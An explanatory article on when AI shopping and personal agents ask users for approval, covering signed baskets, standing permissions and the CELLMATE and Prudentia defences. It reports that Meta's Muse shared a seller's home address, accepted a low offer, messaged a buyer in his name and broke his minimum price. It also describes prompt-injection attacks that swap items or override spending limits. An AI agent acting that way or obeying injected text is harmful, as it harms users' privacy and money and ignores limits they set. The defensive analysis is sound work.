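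In the protocol's original design, the shop first signs the basket, committing itself to the items and the price. The user reviews the basket on their own device. If they approve, the device signs it too, with a key that the agent doesn't have. The signed basket, called a cart mandate, goes to the shop as evidence of the approval. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part. The protocol also lets the user authorise purchases in advance, within set limits.

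If a hostile page replaces the running shoes with a more expensive pair after the user has approved the purchase, the new basket won't match the signatures, so the shop can't present them as approval for it. But if the agent chose size 44 by mistake and the user signed without noticing, the signatures will still match.

European law has required a narrower link of this kind since 2019. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards, a payment provider generally has to authenticate an online payment with two independent factors, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. The customer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. Some payments are exempt, including many below €30.

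The European rule would stop a shop from raising an approved total of €95 to €120 under the same authentication. It wouldn't prevent an order for the wrong size, because it covers only the amount and the payee, and both pairs cost the same. A signed basket also lists the items, so the user can check them and the shop can prove which ones the user approved.

### Who keeps the records?

A single purchase leaves records with several companies:

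| Record | Contents | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet approval | Shop, items, total and chosen card | OpenAI |
| Card payment | Shop, amount, date and token | Card network, bank and the shop's payment provider |
| Order | Items, address and contact details | Shop |
| Agent's activity log | The steps the dot took | OpenAI, which shows it to the user |
| Signed basket, if the shop uses Google's protocol | Items, price and both signatures | Shop, which can present it in a dispute |

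Xcelcor suggests that users check the activity log in ChatGPT once a week. The log could reveal a purchase that the agent made with a stored card and never mentioned.

Payment companies want better records because existing dispute rules are poorly suited to purchases made by agents. Visa's Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that things might change when the consumer's intent was right and the merchant processed the order correctly, but "something happened in the middle". An agent ordering the wrong shoe size would be an example. Forestell said Visa was changing its tokens and the data it captures to prevent such problems. Visa also lists agent identification among the services it will provide for OpenAI.

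Giving banks better evidence for settling disputes can reduce privacy. A bank usually sees the shop and the total, but not the items. If it needs the user's original request and the signed basket to settle a dispute, it also learns what the user wanted and bought. That hardly matters for running shoes, but many people would mind if the order came from a pharmacy.

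## How can the agent ask less often, and what does that risk?

An agent that works while its user is away may have to stop at every question. According to *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's personal agent, Muse, keeps working after the user closes the app and returns when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or making a purchase. If it reaches a checkout at midnight, the delivery slot may be gone by the time the user answers. A task with several such stops could take days, even if the agent's own work takes minutes.

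Frequent questions can also make the answers worse, because people get used to approving. Meta's executives made this point at the launch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user had already authorised.

The agent can ask less often if the user grants a standing permission, a single approval that covers later actions of the same kind. Software can also enforce a fixed rule that sends only certain actions to the user for approval.

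### The Marketplace sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace sales as an experiment. He had listed a Logitech keyboard for CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which draws on screenshots he posted. Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup for that evening.

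The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, waited and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb found out when Muse reported that the pickup had gone wrong. By then, Muse had also sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Meta first said Muse usually asks for permission. According to Robb, in an Associated Press report carried by KSL, Meta later told him it had traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile. He said he had also included his pickup address in a template for answering buyers. Meta didn't confirm this explanation to the Associated Press.

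If it's right, Robb had allowed Muse to answer buyers without asking him each time, and had given it the address to use in those answers. He still expected it to check with him before giving anyone the address or accepting an offer. That was natural, because someone who chooses "always allow" may be thinking of messages about whether the keyboard is still available, and during setup there is no buyer, price or pickup time to consider.

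Confirmation recall doesn't measure this kind of failure, because an action covered by a standing permission no longer requires confirmation. Muse's separate security agent, Sentinel, also misses it. Sentinel checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted, so it can stop Muse from exceeding a permission but can't detect that the permission is broader than the user realises.

Muse also made a different kind of error by breaking a limit the user had stated. For another item, it apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged this pricing error without further comment.

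Robb's experience doesn't show how often such things happen, since people in the United States and Canada had downloaded Muse 11 million times by November, according to The Week's *Muse*. But he wasn't the only user to disagree with Meta about permissions. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including messages. Meta's spokesperson replied that this required the user to switch on two separate settings, but Aten said he hadn't granted those permissions.

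### What can users allow in advance?

Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that Muse currently needs approval for every purchase. For other tasks, the user can let Muse act without asking and choose how long the permission lasts. A time limit helps when someone forgets an old permission, but it probably wouldn't have helped Robb, who heard about the failed pickup within a day of starting his experiment.

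Limits on access can make some confirmations unnecessary without adding much risk. For example, a user can let Muse read email but not send it, so Muse never has to ask for approval to send one. Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox, a rule meant to block the method Brave used against Comet without asking the user anything.

Other products leave different choices to the user:

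| Product | What determines when the agent asks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | The user's settings for each task and connected app | Approval every time |
| OpenAI's dots | Built-in rules, plus any rules the user adds | Approval every time when paying through ChatGPT Wallet |
| Chrome's auto browse | Mainly Google's rules, including a list of sensitive sites | The agent tries to pause first |

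The spending limits that OpenAI plans would let dots ask less often about purchases.

Mistral, a French AI company, offers finer control over the services that users connect to its agent. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, one service can have dozens of functions, each with its own "Always allow" switch. A user can therefore choose to always allow searches but not deletions. However, the switches wouldn't necessarily separate a harmless reply from one that contains a home address, because both may use the same message-sending function. Going through dozens of switches is also tedious, so a user might turn them all on.

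### Rules that the browser enforces

A spending limit written in the chat is only an instruction to the model. Lynette Owens of TrendLife told CBS News that prompt injection can make an agent ignore an instruction such as "Don't spend more than $25." Muse apparently broke Robb's price limit without an attack. A limit is more reliable if software outside the model enforces it.

In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a Chrome extension that checks the requests the browser sends to websites rather than the agent's clicks. A click at the same point on the screen can do different things on different pages, but the request that places an order has a recognisable address. Rules about clicks and navigation are also easy to get around. When the researchers blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it found the site through a search engine.

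Their system works in five steps:

1. The website publishes a list, which the paper calls an agent sitemap, that identifies the requests for actions such as viewing the cart and placing an order.
2. The website or another trusted party writes policies that allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition.
3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the fewest policies that the task needs and fills in any limits. It sees the user's request and the available policies but no web pages, so hostile text can't influence the selection.
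4. The user reviews the policies once and can correct them.
5. The extension checks every request and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

A user might ask the agent to check out on Amazon only if the total is under $50. When the agent places the order, the extension reads the total from the checkout page and compares it with the limit. The agent could still check out two carts of $49 each. Meng and colleagues therefore let the policy count orders, so it can allow only one cart under $50.

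In a test of 209 tasks on shopping, travel and software sites, three models each selected the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks on each type of site. They were less accurate when they also had to fill in limits. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed a limit, Claude Opus 4.5 got everything right in 31, GPT-5.1 in 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26. The user can fix a wrong limit in step 4, but only if they notice it.

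To test the blocking, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The policies allowed only reading and writing project issues, but the scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and stealing access keys. The extension blocked all 12. It also made browsing 7% to 15% slower, a small delay compared with the time the model takes to choose each step.

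All 12 attacks needed an action that the policies forbade. If a policy allows the agent to write comments, the extension doesn't check what the comments contain, so it wouldn't have stopped Muse from putting Robb's address in a permitted message.

The design also depends on websites publishing accurate lists. Meng and colleagues expect websites to do this to protect their users, but the researchers had to write the GitLab list themselves. Amazon, their main shopping example, bans agent purchases, so it has little reason to help agents make them safely.

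### Asking only when outside text may have influenced the agent

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces approvals by tracking where information comes from. It labels the user's request as trusted, and emails, posts and other outside content as untrusted. If the model has read only trusted information, it can take a consequential action without asking, because no attacker could have influenced the decision. Once it has read untrusted text, such an action needs approval. Under separate rules, the agent can send private data only to people who are allowed to read it, unless the decision to send it was free of outside influence.

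The paper measures how much these agents depend on people in two ways:

Approval load = total approvals needed in all the tasks that the agent completes

TCR@k = share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k approvals

TCR stands for task completion rate, so TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes without asking anything. The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

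| Agent | Approval load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when the labels require it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, the researchers' agent | About 17 | 59.1% |

Most of the reduction in approvals comes from the labels and from FIDES, an earlier system. FIDES stores untrusted text where the main model can pass it on without reading it, so the model can, for example, forward an email without seeing any instructions hidden inside.

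Prudentia also shows the model which actions will need approval, so that it can plan around them. With another model, o4-mini, this almost halved the approval load compared with FIDES, from 36.8 to 19.2, but the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action. If the user vouches for the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. But the user is then approving the actions in advance, so if they overlook a malicious item, the agent can act on it without another question.

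In a second test, on copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. With the agent that asked before every consequential action, attacks diverted the model in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. However, the tasks only involved posting a given comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read what other people had written.

Choosing running shoes is different because the agent has to read product pages. Prudentia would often have to ask before placing the order, which is when an ordinary agent asks anyway. The test also treated the sites' own buttons and menus as trusted, which would be a mistake at a fake shop.

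Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. Volunteers in the approval studies did much worse, so an agent that asks about everything would be less safe in practice than the comparison implies, which strengthens the case for stopping attacks without relying on the user. But the labels protect only against outside influence. If the model misunderstands a trusted request and picks the wrong recipient, the agent can act without asking. The researchers say their method can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on the model's mistakes.

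### A rule for groceries under $100

Suppose a household orders groceries once a week, and 45 of the year's 52 orders cost less than $100. The user lets the agent place orders under $100 without asking. Muse requires approval for every purchase, so it wouldn't support this rule, but a policy like the one in *CELLMATE* could enforce it.

The agent now asks seven times a year instead of 52. If one order in 20 contains a serious mistake, roughly the rate in OpenAI's early test of Operator, two or three of the 45 orders it no longer asks about will be wrong. If the user would have caught half of those mistakes, the rule lets through about one more bad order a year.

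At 16 seconds per question, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the rule saves the user only 12 minutes of reading a year. The bigger benefit is that the orders don't wait for an answer, so someone who always answers within a few minutes gains little.

How much the extra bad order matters depends on the mistake:

| Mistake | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|
| 20 bottles of olive oil instead of two, total $190 | The agent has to ask |
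| Bread with nuts for someone with an allergy, total $62 | The order goes through |
| Delivery to an old address, total $80 | The order goes through |
| The same $60 basket ordered twice | Both orders go through, unless the rule limits their number |
| A $90 gift card added because of hostile text | The order goes through, unless the rule also restricts the items |

The price limit catches only mistakes that make the order expensive. Without a limit on the number of orders, a hijacked agent could spend $990 on ten $99 orders without asking. Allowing only one order a week, from one named shop to one address, would cap the loss at $100 a week and stop the delivery to the old address. It still wouldn't catch the bread, so a household with a serious allergy should either keep the confirmation or have the software check each item against a fixed list.

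### When is approval in advance worth the risk?

Asking less often makes the most sense when the user already knows the important details and can easily fix a mistake. Reordering the same groceries meets the first condition, and providers can help with the second. According to Meta, eligible purchases that Muse makes through Stripe's Link wallet come with free returns. That makes buying the wrong shoes less of a problem, although Muse still asks before buying them.

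An agent can also save a lot of time on reading tasks without asking many questions. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm, told CBS News that an agent searched his Gmail for receipts and found several unused subscriptions in ten minutes, a job he estimated would have taken him hours. The agent needed broad access to his private messages, but the search didn't require it to send or buy anything.

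Approval in advance works badly when the important details appear only later. Robb could have judged the pickup easily if Muse had shown him the buyer, the price and the time. Meta keeps a full record of what Muse does, but reading it afterwards wouldn't have undone the sharing of the address. Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo past sharing either, because the agent keeps what it has already seen, as Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press.

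Users may also grant broader permissions as they get used to the agent. The Conversation's *Meta wants AI agents to handle your daily tasks* points out that every successful transaction builds a little more trust, and that Muse's settings let people change how often it asks. But 30 correct grocery orders are poor evidence that an agent can negotiate with strangers. If an agent with broader permissions buys something the user didn't want, the user may still have to pay for it.

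After the failed pickup, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to another pickup. This check is well chosen because it comes once per sale, when the details are known, and leaves Muse free to answer routine messages. But he gave the rule in the chat, so it works only if the model follows it, and Muse had apparently not kept to his minimum price. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.
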